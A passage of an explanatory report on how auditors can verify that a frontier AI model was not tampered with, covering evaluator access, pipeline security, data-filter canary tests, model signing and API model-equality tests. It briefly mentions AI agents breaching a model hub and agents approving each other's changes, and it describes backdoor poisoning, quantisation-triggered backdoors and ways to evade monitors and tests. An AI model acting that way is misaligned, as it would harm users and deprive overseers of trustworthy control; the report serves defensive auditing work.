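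The developers' reasons are security and intellectual property. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The Straits Times reports that companies also worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. I take these reasons seriously. Someone who knows which actions a monitoring system misses, for example, can use that knowledge to evade it.

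But the reasons justify some restrictions better than others. They justify keeping source code on company devices and running background checks on the people who read it. They are a weaker justification for choosing which employees an evaluator may question, and they don't obviously explain why METR should study one training run when it asked to survey misalignment broadly. There may be practical explanations, such as the staff time a wider survey would take. Still, the hospital couldn't learn from any of OpenAI's four assessments, as announced, whether OpenAI's access limits and change approvals worked, and it would need to know that to estimate p.

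### What evaluators may publish

METR had more freedom to publish in its pilot than in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it couldn't publish without OpenAI's approval. The four companies in the pilot decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR states at the top of the report, in a redaction summary statement, that no company redacted anything important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

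Such a statement gives readers an independent judgement on what they can't see. But METR acknowledges that it mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant, which was a subjective decision, and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. Any company could also have left the pilot silently before approving the disclosure of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad.

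The summer exercise at OpenAI was more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions.

Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR, in the top tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what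 they cover.

Apollo's redaction terms at OpenAI resemble METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. Apollo can publish information it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

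That restriction could matter a great deal. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, on why auditors "need access to people, primarily". Chiodo's reason is that a million documents are as useless to them as none. If an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues routinely skip change approval, but no document confirms it and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest.

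Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also quotes, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She may well be right, which makes the right to disclose a redaction important. If the hospital knows that a report is missing its evidence on post-training data, it can discount the report accordingly. Brundage and colleagues go further and want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

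### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

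Money is the usual threat to an auditor's independence. Accounting failures such as Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of an auditor earning most of its revenue from a few large clients. The rules therefore get stricter at higher assurance levels. At level 1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they also spread their revenue over more clients and observe cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs. From level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

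METR already meets that last condition, since it accepts no payment for risk assessments and is funded by donations. But developers give it model access and free usage, and it couldn't do most of this work without their cooperation. In its pilot report, METR admits that its need for good relationships affected both the terms it offered and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims about companies when the claims were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

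Dependence of this kind hasn't stopped METR from publicly criticizing Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March and described Anthropic's redactions for the public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic risk report and wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. This public disagreement evidently didn't end the relationship, since five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator.

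Chiodo points out that auditors who work inside a company for months get a desk and a badge, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, but each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

Auditors also have too much to read. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the six than not have them. His objection defeats a claim about the whole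 company, but it is much weaker against a claim about one model and the few systems that can alter it.

### Auditors as a security risk

An auditor with a company laptop and access to internal tools is a security risk like any other insider, because an attacker can steal the auditor's password or recruit the auditor. Evaluators who work for several developers also accumulate notes on the weaknesses of all of them, which makes these evaluators attractive targets. METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

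Deeper access therefore raises the detection rate, but it may also raise p. Suppose it raises detection from 20% to 60%, while the extra accounts and devices add half a percentage point to the chance of tampering. At a developer with poor security, p goes from 5% to 5.5%, and the chance of tampering given a clean result still falls, from 4.0% to 2.3%. At a well-secured developer, p goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the chance of tampering given a clean result triples, from 0.08% to 0.24%.

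The half-point is a guess, and it is probably too high for the well-secured developer, because that developer would limit what an auditor's account could do. Most audit work needs only read access. When auditors have to retrain a model or remove its filters, they can use a copy with no connection back to the served system. With those limits, deeper access adds much more to the risk of theft than to the risk of tampering.

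Brundage and colleagues suggest further precautions from other industries, such as having auditors work on the premises, giving different auditors different parts of the material, and making them liable for leaks. Some precautions make the auditor less independent. The person who accompanied METR and Redwood around OpenAI protected the code, but could also have noticed which parts interested them. A company laptop presumably lets the company log every file the auditor opens. If a manager sits in on an interview, an engineer may not mention skipped approvals. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

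Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that protect the developer's secrets and prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one built on secure enclaves, but so far only with small, non-production systems.

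## Checking the security of the pipeline before testing the model

Once the claim is settled, the auditor of the hospital's model needs to find out who could have tampered with it and whether tampering would have left a trace. The developer will probably offer its security policy first. A policy describes what staff should do, so the auditor also needs evidence of what they did, preferably exported from the developer's systems while the auditor watches.

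The auditor can't read everything, and sampling detects carelessness much better than tampering. Suppose engineers changed the post-training data 10,000 times last year. The auditor picks 59 changes at random and finds a proper approval for each. If 5% of all changes had lacked approval, a sample of 59 would have had only about a 5% chance of missing them all, so the control probably works on most days. But if an attacker made a single malicious change, the sample had only about a 0.6% chance of including it. It therefore makes sense to sample large groups and check every item in the small groups that matter most, such as releases, filter updates and accounts that can overwrite the final weights.

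It is also better to sample from the storage system's list of changed files and look for the approval behind each change. An auditor who samples from the approval records will find an approval every time and will miss changes that nobody approved.

### Access, approval and logs

The auditor first checks who can change each part of the pipeline. The developer should export a list of every account with write access to the training data, training code, checkpoints, final weights or settings of the served model, including accounts that programs use and administrators who can grant themselves access. The auditor checks every account that can write to the final weights, samples perhaps 30 of the others, and asks why each holder needs access. An engineer without write access can then try to overwrite a decoy file. Failures include an active account for someone who has left, a shared password, and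 a group containing all research staff that can overwrite checkpoints.

Experts disagree about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Of the 32 experts RAND (2024) interviewed about preventing weight theft, some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A small number is easier to justify for write access, because few of the many researchers who need to run a model also need to replace it.

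Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve each production deployment, dataset change and data filter update. For each deployment, they want a record of who approved it, what testing took place and how the model should behave. The auditor should check every deployment and a sample of the dataset changes, including when each was submitted and approved, because someone who approves a 3,000-line change four seconds after a colleague submits it has not reviewed it. The auditor should also worry if staff use the emergency route every week, or if one administrator can switch the rule off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, suggests enforcing the rule technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that nobody can act alone.

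All of this evidence relies on logs. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones, such as write-once drives. A cheaper method is to put the hash of each log entry into the next one and give the latest hash to an outsider every day. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to change every later hash, and the new hashes won't match the ones the outsider holds.

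The auditor asks who can delete or edit log entries and compares a few days of the log with an independent record, such as the cloud provider's. The auditor can also have someone make a few harmless changes at times that only the auditor knows, and then look for them in the log. If one is missing, other entries may be missing too. The pipeline fails this check if the log has gaps or if the people who run the training cluster also control its logs. Even a complete, unaltered log may be wrong, because the system may have recorded something incorrectly at the time.

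### Software and keys

Developers build training systems largely out of other people's software. Dependency confusion is an attack in which someone publishes a package under the same name as one of the developer's internal packages, and the installer fetches the wrong one. The auditor should ask for the exact version and hash of every package used in the training run, pick about 30, and compare them with copies obtained separately from the publishers. Rebuilding the whole software environment from the list is a stronger test. The control has failed if the list gives only "latest version" instead of exact versions, or if training machines can install packages straight from the public internet.

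Downloaded models need the same treatment, because loading a file in some formats can run code. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* warns that an attacker can replace a published model with malware, and notes that attackers have already exploited some of the weaknesses it describes. Model hubs are also targets, as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed.

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every outside file must pass before it reaches a trusted system. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint in a risky format with no identified signer. The gate quarantines the file, records the missing evidence, and requests a safer format or proof of origin. If a trial in an isolated environment then reveals unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the file. If a developer has such a gate, the auditor should ask for the list of exceptions, because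 engineers in a hurry are likely to request them.

A developer has few signing keys, so the auditor can check them all. RAND expects even a modestly secured developer to keep the keys that encrypt its weights in a key management system, and keys that sign files should be protected at least as carefully. The auditor asks for evidence of where each key is stored and who can use it, and for a log of every use, then matches signed files to the logged uses. If a signed file has no matching entry, either the log is incomplete or someone has a copy of the key. Storing a key in a source-code file is an obvious failure. A less obvious one is a system that signs whatever the build software sends it, because the signature then doesn't show whether a person approved the file.

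### Insiders and AI agents

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Vetting and monitoring increase with sensitivity, and vetting ranges from basic background checks to verified interviews with the employee and their references. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting may not be enough against the most capable states and that governments may have to help.

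An auditor can check the programme without reading personnel files, which would raise privacy problems. The developer can supply a list of sensitive roles with the date of each holder's last vetting. For everyone who left a sensitive role in the past year, the auditor compares the last working day with the day their accounts closed. Anonymised records of past concerns show whether anyone acted on those concerns. Most importantly, the auditor checks whether the programme covers executives, because if it exempts them, it can't address the management problem described earlier.

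Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that build different stages of the data filters, so that no insider knows the whole system. They admit that this makes the filters harder to improve and concentrates power in the few people who do know everything, so the auditor should find out who those people are.

AI agents need their own access list. The auditor should ask whether each agent has a separate account or uses an engineer's login. With a shared login, the agent can do whatever the engineer can, and the auditor can't tell from the log which of them made a change. The auditor can pick 20 changes that agents wrote and find the person who reviewed each one. The auditor can also check whether an agent's account can write to the data that will train the next model, and whether one agent can approve another's change. Either is a failure, and the second is more serious if both agents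 run on the same model.

Thiergart and colleagues would let models run research experiments only in confined environments, away from the systems that hold the most sensitive weights. They designed this arrangement mostly with hostile states in mind, and their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. An auditor worried about misaligned agents should therefore not assume that a developer following the draft has addressed that risk.

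### Data filters and canary tests

An attacker who can change a data filter can get poisoned data past it without having to disguise the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe two such attacks: replacing the filter with a less accurate one, and interfering with its development, for example by poisoning its training data. The auditor should ask who can read the filters and who can change them, and should check that a second person approved every update.

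A canary test checks whether the filter works. The auditor plants known malicious samples and sees whether the filter catches them:

1. The auditor prepares, say, 300 bad samples of kinds the filter is supposed to catch, along with some harmless samples that look similar. The harmless ones are necessary because a filter that rejected everything would otherwise pass.
2. Someone outside the filter team inserts the samples where outside data enters the pipeline, so that the test also covers any route around the filter.
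3. The auditor looks for the samples in the data that comes out.
4. Staff remove any that got through before training begins.

Suppose the developer says the filter misses 1% of such samples. The auditor would expect about three of the 300 to get through. If 12 do, the developer's figure is almost certainly wrong, since a filter that missed 1% would let that many through less than once in 10,000 tests.

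To find out whether the filter is weak or someone has altered it, the auditor can run the same samples through a saved copy of the last approved version. If the saved copy catches samples that the current filter misses, someone changed the filter, and an approved change should explain the difference. If both versions miss them, the filter is probably weak, although an attacker may have altered it before anyone saved the copy.

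If none of the 300 samples gets through, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 samples.

Even a filter that misses only 0.1% of poisoned text might not be good enough. Banerjee and Aarne start from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents, or roughly 287,000 tokens (fragments of text), to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They then consider a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter misses 0.1% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens for enough to survive, which is only 0.00029% of the training data. If it misses 1%, the attacker needs about 29 million. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for the larger model, which nobody has shown. It also assumes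 that the poisoned text is of average difficulty to detect, but an attacker who has studied the filter would produce text that is harder to catch.

Canaries test only for known attacks. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects the data behind Phantom Transfer, the attack that got past an informed judge. An insider could also train the filter to recognise the canaries, so the auditor should write new ones each time and not show them to the filter team.

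### RAND's security levels and their limits

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop most professional attackers looking for an easy target, but it doesn't cover insiders. The figures for the higher levels are the ones Banerjee and Aarne use. The last column gives the number of independent layers of defence that RAND expects.

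| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Budget | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders | About 10 | Up to $1 million | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | About 100 for a year | Up to $10 million | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 over several years | Up to $1 billion | 8 |

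These levels describe the developer's defences, while the AI Assurance Levels describe how thoroughly auditors have examined the developer. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

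Level 3 largely fails to address nation-states, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely to tamper with a model. A bigger problem for an auditor is that RAND designed the levels against theft, and explicitly left out data poisoning and the protection of a model's integrity. Part of its reasoning doesn't carry over to tampering. RAND points out that the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, but 250 poisoned documents are tiny. It also focused on weights rather than training data partly because developers often get their data from public sources and have less control over it, but that gives an attacker an opportunity to poison the model.

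For example, level 4 requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored, but this doesn't stop anyone from sending in a poisoned dataset or swapping the weights file. Other measures help against tampering, such as level 3's approval by several people and regular comparison of systems with a clean baseline, and level 4's hardware protection for logs. An auditor can therefore give a developer credit for those controls, but not for the level as a whole.

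Thiergart and colleagues come closer to what an auditor needs, because integrity is one of their aims. They propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing whatever is flagged. But they write that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. RAND has since extended its approach to cover research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which again focuses mainly on unauthorised disclosure.

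### What developers say about their own security

Developers commonly promise some model-weight security, but the promises vary a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such promises in 11 published policies.

In 2025, Anthropic said it had put its "ASL-3" security standard in place. The standard was meant to stop most attackers from stealing weights, but it did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic or some insiders who can request access to systems that process weights. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 fell short of that level in this respect. Google DeepMind said it had reached RAND's level 2. xAI said its security could prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. OpenAI's policy described a "High" standard without specifying which attackers it should stop.

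Outside estimates conflict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claims that no company met level 3. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts frontier companies broadly at level 3. Security may have improved in between, and the two sources may also apply the level differently. RAND presents its lists of measures as benchmarks to inform security teams, not as a complete standard, so there is no agreed test for whether a company has reached a level.

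No outside party appears to have publicly confirmed any of these companies' levels by inspection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits but finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. The closest thing to an inspection is METR and Redwood's summer review of how OpenAI monitors its agents, which covered only one control and found flaws. The auditor of the hospital's model should therefore treat a stated level as a claim to check. The developers' statements above all concern theft, so even a confirmed one would leave most of the checklist unverified.

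### Three compromises and the claims they would have spoiled

DeepSeek's R1 was poisoned in 2025 using only public code repositories. DeepSeek's filters either didn't recognise the malicious text or didn't examine it, and a canary test with similar text might have revealed this before training. An audit claim that the developer had screened its data for attempts to weaken the safety rules would have been false, even if the served weights matched the approved ones.

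In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a third-party contractor's access. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, this happened on the day Anthropic launched the model's limited release. The contractor's access lacked tight limits on what it allowed and who could use it. The breach would have invalidated a claim that only approved organisations had used the model. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so the breach wouldn't by itself have invalidated a claim about them, but an auditor would have wanted proof that the same access couldn't write to anything.

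A software supply-chain incident in the same month forced OpenAI to replace certificates for its Mac software. These certificates let a computer check that a program comes from its stated maker. The compromise came through outside software, so the check on dependencies had failed somewhere. Replacing a certificate is a sensible precaution whenever an outsider might have reached its signing key. If an outsider might have reached a key that signs model weights, an auditor could no longer rely on a signature alone to show that a file was approved. The auditor would need a hash that someone else had recorded before the incident.

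### The cost of slower research

All of these controls slow people down. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of them impose significant "productivity taxes", and see this as a reason companies don't adopt them. The higher security levels would slow work much more. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights, and their limits on data transfer might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. If only one company adopted these measures, it could fall behind its rivals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each further layer of protection costs more, while much of the benefit goes to society rather than to the company that pays.

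This is a strong objection to demanding level 5 from a single company, which is why *AI Security Priorities* calls for governments to share the cost. It is a weak objection to most of the checklist, because closing old accounts, protecting logs and giving agents their own logins should take little of a researcher's time. Developers can also apply the strictest rules to only a few systems. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers can still try out untested code, but only in confined environments away from the sensitive weights.

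Weak security can also slow research later. If an auditor finds suspicious data and the developer can't tell from the logs when it was added, months of checkpoints may have to be discarded. Banerjee and Aarne say that restarting a training run because of poisoned pre-training data would be "financially catastrophic". Nobody knows how often this would happen, so nobody can show that the controls pay for themselves, but the cheap ones would not have to prevent many restarts to be worthwhile.

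### Deciding which claims can go ahead

Tan and colleagues' gate allows, quarantines or blocks a file, depending on the evidence. An auditor can sort claims in a similar way once the checklist is complete. Claims about demonstrated faults can be allowed whatever security gap the auditor finds. In the table, a "held copy" is a copy of the weights that the auditor has hashed and keeps on a separate, clean machine.

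| Gap | Can proceed | Needs a caveat | Must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many accounts can write to the weights, but the logs are sound | Tests of the held copy | "Nobody changed the weights without approval" | "Users receive the tested model" |
| People can approve their own changes | Ordinary performance of the held copy | A clean backdoor test | "A second person reviewed every change" |
| Logs are missing or editable | Ordinary performance of the held copy | A clean backdoor test | Any claim about who changed what in that period |
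| Nobody checked the outside software | Tests of the held copy | Training records from the affected machines | Test scores from the affected machines |
| Someone may have copied a signing key | Comparison with a hash that an outsider recorded earlier | Signatures that an outsider can date to before the exposure | Claims that rest on later signatures |
| Controls exempt executives | Ordinary performance on the auditor's own tests | Every clean result | "Nobody at the company could have tampered" |
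| AI agents share staff accounts | Tests of the held copy | "Nobody changed the data without approval" | Claims about what agents did |
| The filter fails its canary test | Comparison of the weights with the approved hash | A clean backdoor test | "The developer screened out known attacks" |

Suppose the hospital's auditor finds two gaps. Staff could edit the log of changes to the post-training data until June, and 12 of the 300 canaries got through the filter. The auditor can still run the network-intrusion test on the held copy, because the test measures what that copy does on a stated set of tasks. The auditor can also look for backdoors, but will need to add a caveat if the search finds none.

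Two claims have to wait. The developer can repair the filter, run it again over the old data and repeat the canary test. If the new filter finds poison that the model has already learned from, however, the developer will have to decide whether to retrain. The claim about approvals before June may never go ahead for this model. For the backdoor test, the auditor could write:

> We found no backdoor in the copy we tested. Until June, staff could edit the record of changes to the model's post-training data, and the data filter missed 12 of 300 known malicious samples. We therefore can't say how likely it is that someone tampered with the model before we received it.

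## Establishing which weights were audited and which are in use

The auditor tests the held copy, but the hospital's staff will get answers from whatever model the developer has loaded onto its servers. An auditor who can read the files in both places can check whether they are identical. If the hospital uses the model through an API, it has no file to check, so the auditor has to work out from the answers which model is running.

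### Hashing and signing the files

A model usually comes as a folder. The weights take up most of it and are often split across dozens of files. The folder also contains a configuration file that describes the architecture and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Someone who alters the tokenizer can change the model's answers without touching the weights, so the auditor has to identify the whole folder.

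The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, along with a free tool. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. The steps are:

1. List every file in the folder.
2. Hash each file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
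3. Sign the list. One signature covers all the names and hashes, so nobody can combine the approved weights with a different tokenizer. The signature goes into a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. Record the signature in a public log, where outsiders can see it and nobody can quietly remove it.
5. Verify before loading. Whoever is about to run the model hashes the files again, compares each hash with the signed list, and checks that the signer is the one they expected.

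The tool does most of this with two commands, `model_signing sign` and `model_signing verify`.

When a model is signed and verified matters as much as the cryptography. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that a model be signed as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. CoSAI also recommends verifying the model immediately after download and ideally again just before it is loaded into memory. The second check can detect a swap made after the first. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, also want a check whenever one model becomes an input to another.

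CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claims about a model: its hash, how it was produced, and its properties, such as a test score. Parties other than the developer can also add claims. The hospital's auditor could therefore sign a statement that the model in the folder with this hash completed none of the 40 network-intrusion tasks.

### Developer-held keys and Sigstore identities

Traditionally, a developer keeps a secret signing key for years. Anyone who steals the key can sign malicious files, and the signatures will look genuine until the developer discovers the theft and warns everyone who relies on the key.

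Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system first proves its identity, which may be an employee's or an automated job's. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and lasts only long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the model and puts the signature and certificate in a public log. Verifiers can use the log entry even after the certificate expires, so the developer has no old key to guard.

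An attacker who takes over the login can still sign a malicious model, but the signature appears in the log, where the developer can notice a release it never approved. This works only if someone is watching the log, so the auditor should ask who does that and what happened the last time an unexpected entry appeared.

A developer with secret models may not want to announce each one in a public log. The OpenSSF format also allows private Sigstore installations and ordinary keys. But the developer could rewrite the history of a private log, so an outsider should regularly receive the log's latest hash.

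### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular key or login signed exactly these bytes. Like a matching hash, it doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the developer may have signed a model that already contained a backdoor. Google, which proposed signing models with Sigstore, lists a compromised training process among the attacks that signing doesn't address.

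A signature also doesn't show that the signer was honest or uncompromised. CoSAI's remedy for false claims is for people to stop trusting the identity that made them. This may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't protect the first hospital that relies on a false claim.

A developer also signs many models over time, so an attacker could give the hospital last year's version, with a valid signature and a flaw the developer has since fixed. To rule this out, the hospital has to check both who signed the weights and whether their hash matches the one in the audit report.

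File formats that can run code when loaded need a separate scan. Pickle, a Python format common among older models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, which can include a command to run any program. If an engineer copied a malicious pickle file into the folder before the developer signed the folder, the signature check will pass and the program will run. A scanner reads the instructions without executing them and flags suspicious commands.

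Scanners can miss unfamiliar tricks, so banning the format is safer. CoSAI gives such a ban as its example of a rule that a model's user might enforce. The developer can convert the model to a format that holds only numbers and labels, but the converted files will have new hashes and need a new signature. Neither scanning nor converting the files will detect or remove a backdoor in the weights.

### One changed weight and a compressed copy

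If someone flips the last bit of a weight of 0.0127, stored in the 16-bit format many models use, the weight changes by less than 1%. In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, this will almost certainly make no visible difference to the answers, but the weight file's new hash will look completely unrelated to the old one.

A mismatch does not show the size of the change, so a disk error looks the same as a wholesale replacement. An auditor with access to both files can compare them directly to find out which weights differ.

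Lower-precision copies cause a bigger problem in practice. To save memory, people often quantise a model, storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This changes nearly every weight slightly, so the copy has a new hash and the developer's signature on the original doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy, often a third party, could sign it. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who has planted a backdoor in the copy can sign it just as validly.

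They propose a signed link between the original weights and the quantised copy. Whoever makes the copy signs a statement containing the hash of the original, the exact quantisation recipe, the calibration data, the tokenizer and other non-weight files, and the software and hardware settings. Anyone with the original can then repeat the process and check that the result matches the copy bit for bit.

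Hardly any repositories of quantised models record the full environment in which the copy was made. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded on Hugging Face and found none that did, partly because the file format has no field for it. The gap looks fixable. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

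Liu and Tsai rely on exact reproduction because accepting a copy that nearly matches the expected one would leave room for tampering. They estimate that someone could then scatter changes over up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with 8 billion, without the changes standing out from normal variation. A targeted edit evaded their statistical test altogether.

An attacker can design the original weights so that the model behaves well at full precision and badly once it is quantised. Reproducing the quantisation exactly would not reveal this, because the signed link between the original weights and the 4-bit copy would still be accurate. If the hospital is going to use the 4-bit copy, the auditor has to test that copy.

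### Why training has no reference hash

Ideally, the auditor would compare the hash of the weights with the hash that honest training should have produced, much as Wheeler's check does for compilers. But repeating a training run normally gives different weights.

One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add billions of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how the work is divided. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that some operations add results in whatever order they arrive. During training, each small difference affects the next update to the weights, so the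 differences build up over months.

The final hash doesn't exist until the training software writes the weights file and someone records the hash. Linking the file to its training data requires other evidence, such as proofs about training, which is part of checking the model's lineage.

Each checkpoint also has its own hash, so SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 strictly apply only to the two pre-release checkpoints it tested. Applying them to the released model requires an argument that later training didn't change the relevant behaviour.

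### Comparing an API's answers with reference answers

When the model is behind an API, the auditor can still ask whether its answers look like those of the tested model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They sent the same prompts to an API and to reference weights, collected several answers to each, and counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token or character. They then computed:

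D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API)

S is the average number of matching positions between pairs of answers from the two named sources. If that average is 12 for pairs of reference answers, pairs of API answers, and mixed pairs, then D is 0. If only the average for mixed pairs falls to 9, D rises to 6. To test whether a given D could be due to chance, the researchers simulated many comparisons in which both sets of answers came from the reference.

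With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was good at detecting 4-bit and 8-bit copies and watermarked outputs, but much worse at detecting copies that used 16 bits instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. At the test's false alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Some endpoints differed from the reference about as much as a different model would. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

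A failed test shows that something differs, but not what. The provider may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings. A pass is good evidence against crude substitution but almost no evidence against a backdoor.

Providers can also cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test queries and answer them with the correct model, or that randomly mix answers from two models. Mixing is hard to detect because D measures a squared distance. If a provider sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, D is a hundredth of what it would be if every request went to that model, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore treats robustness to dishonest providers as a requirement for any such test,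 along with accuracy and few queries.

The hospital's model has no public weights, but its auditor could produce reference answers from the held copy, using the API's system prompt and sampling settings. After that, cheaper methods can detect changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. The method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

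Many APIs don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely to come next, because a slight change to the model can change which one it outputs. This requires only the visible answer. Both methods detect changes since the first measurement, so they can't show whether the provider was already serving the wrong model at that point.

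### Rechecking individual answers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed methods to check whether a particular model produced a particular answer. A language model scores every possible next token, and the serving software picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so someone with the weights, the full prompt, the settings and the seed can repeat the choice.

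*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recheck answers. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the copy would have picked at each position. Over 98% of the tokens match when the provider is honest, and rounding explains the rest. For each mismatch, the verifier measures how far the trusted copy scored its own token above the provider's, then averages over many tokens.

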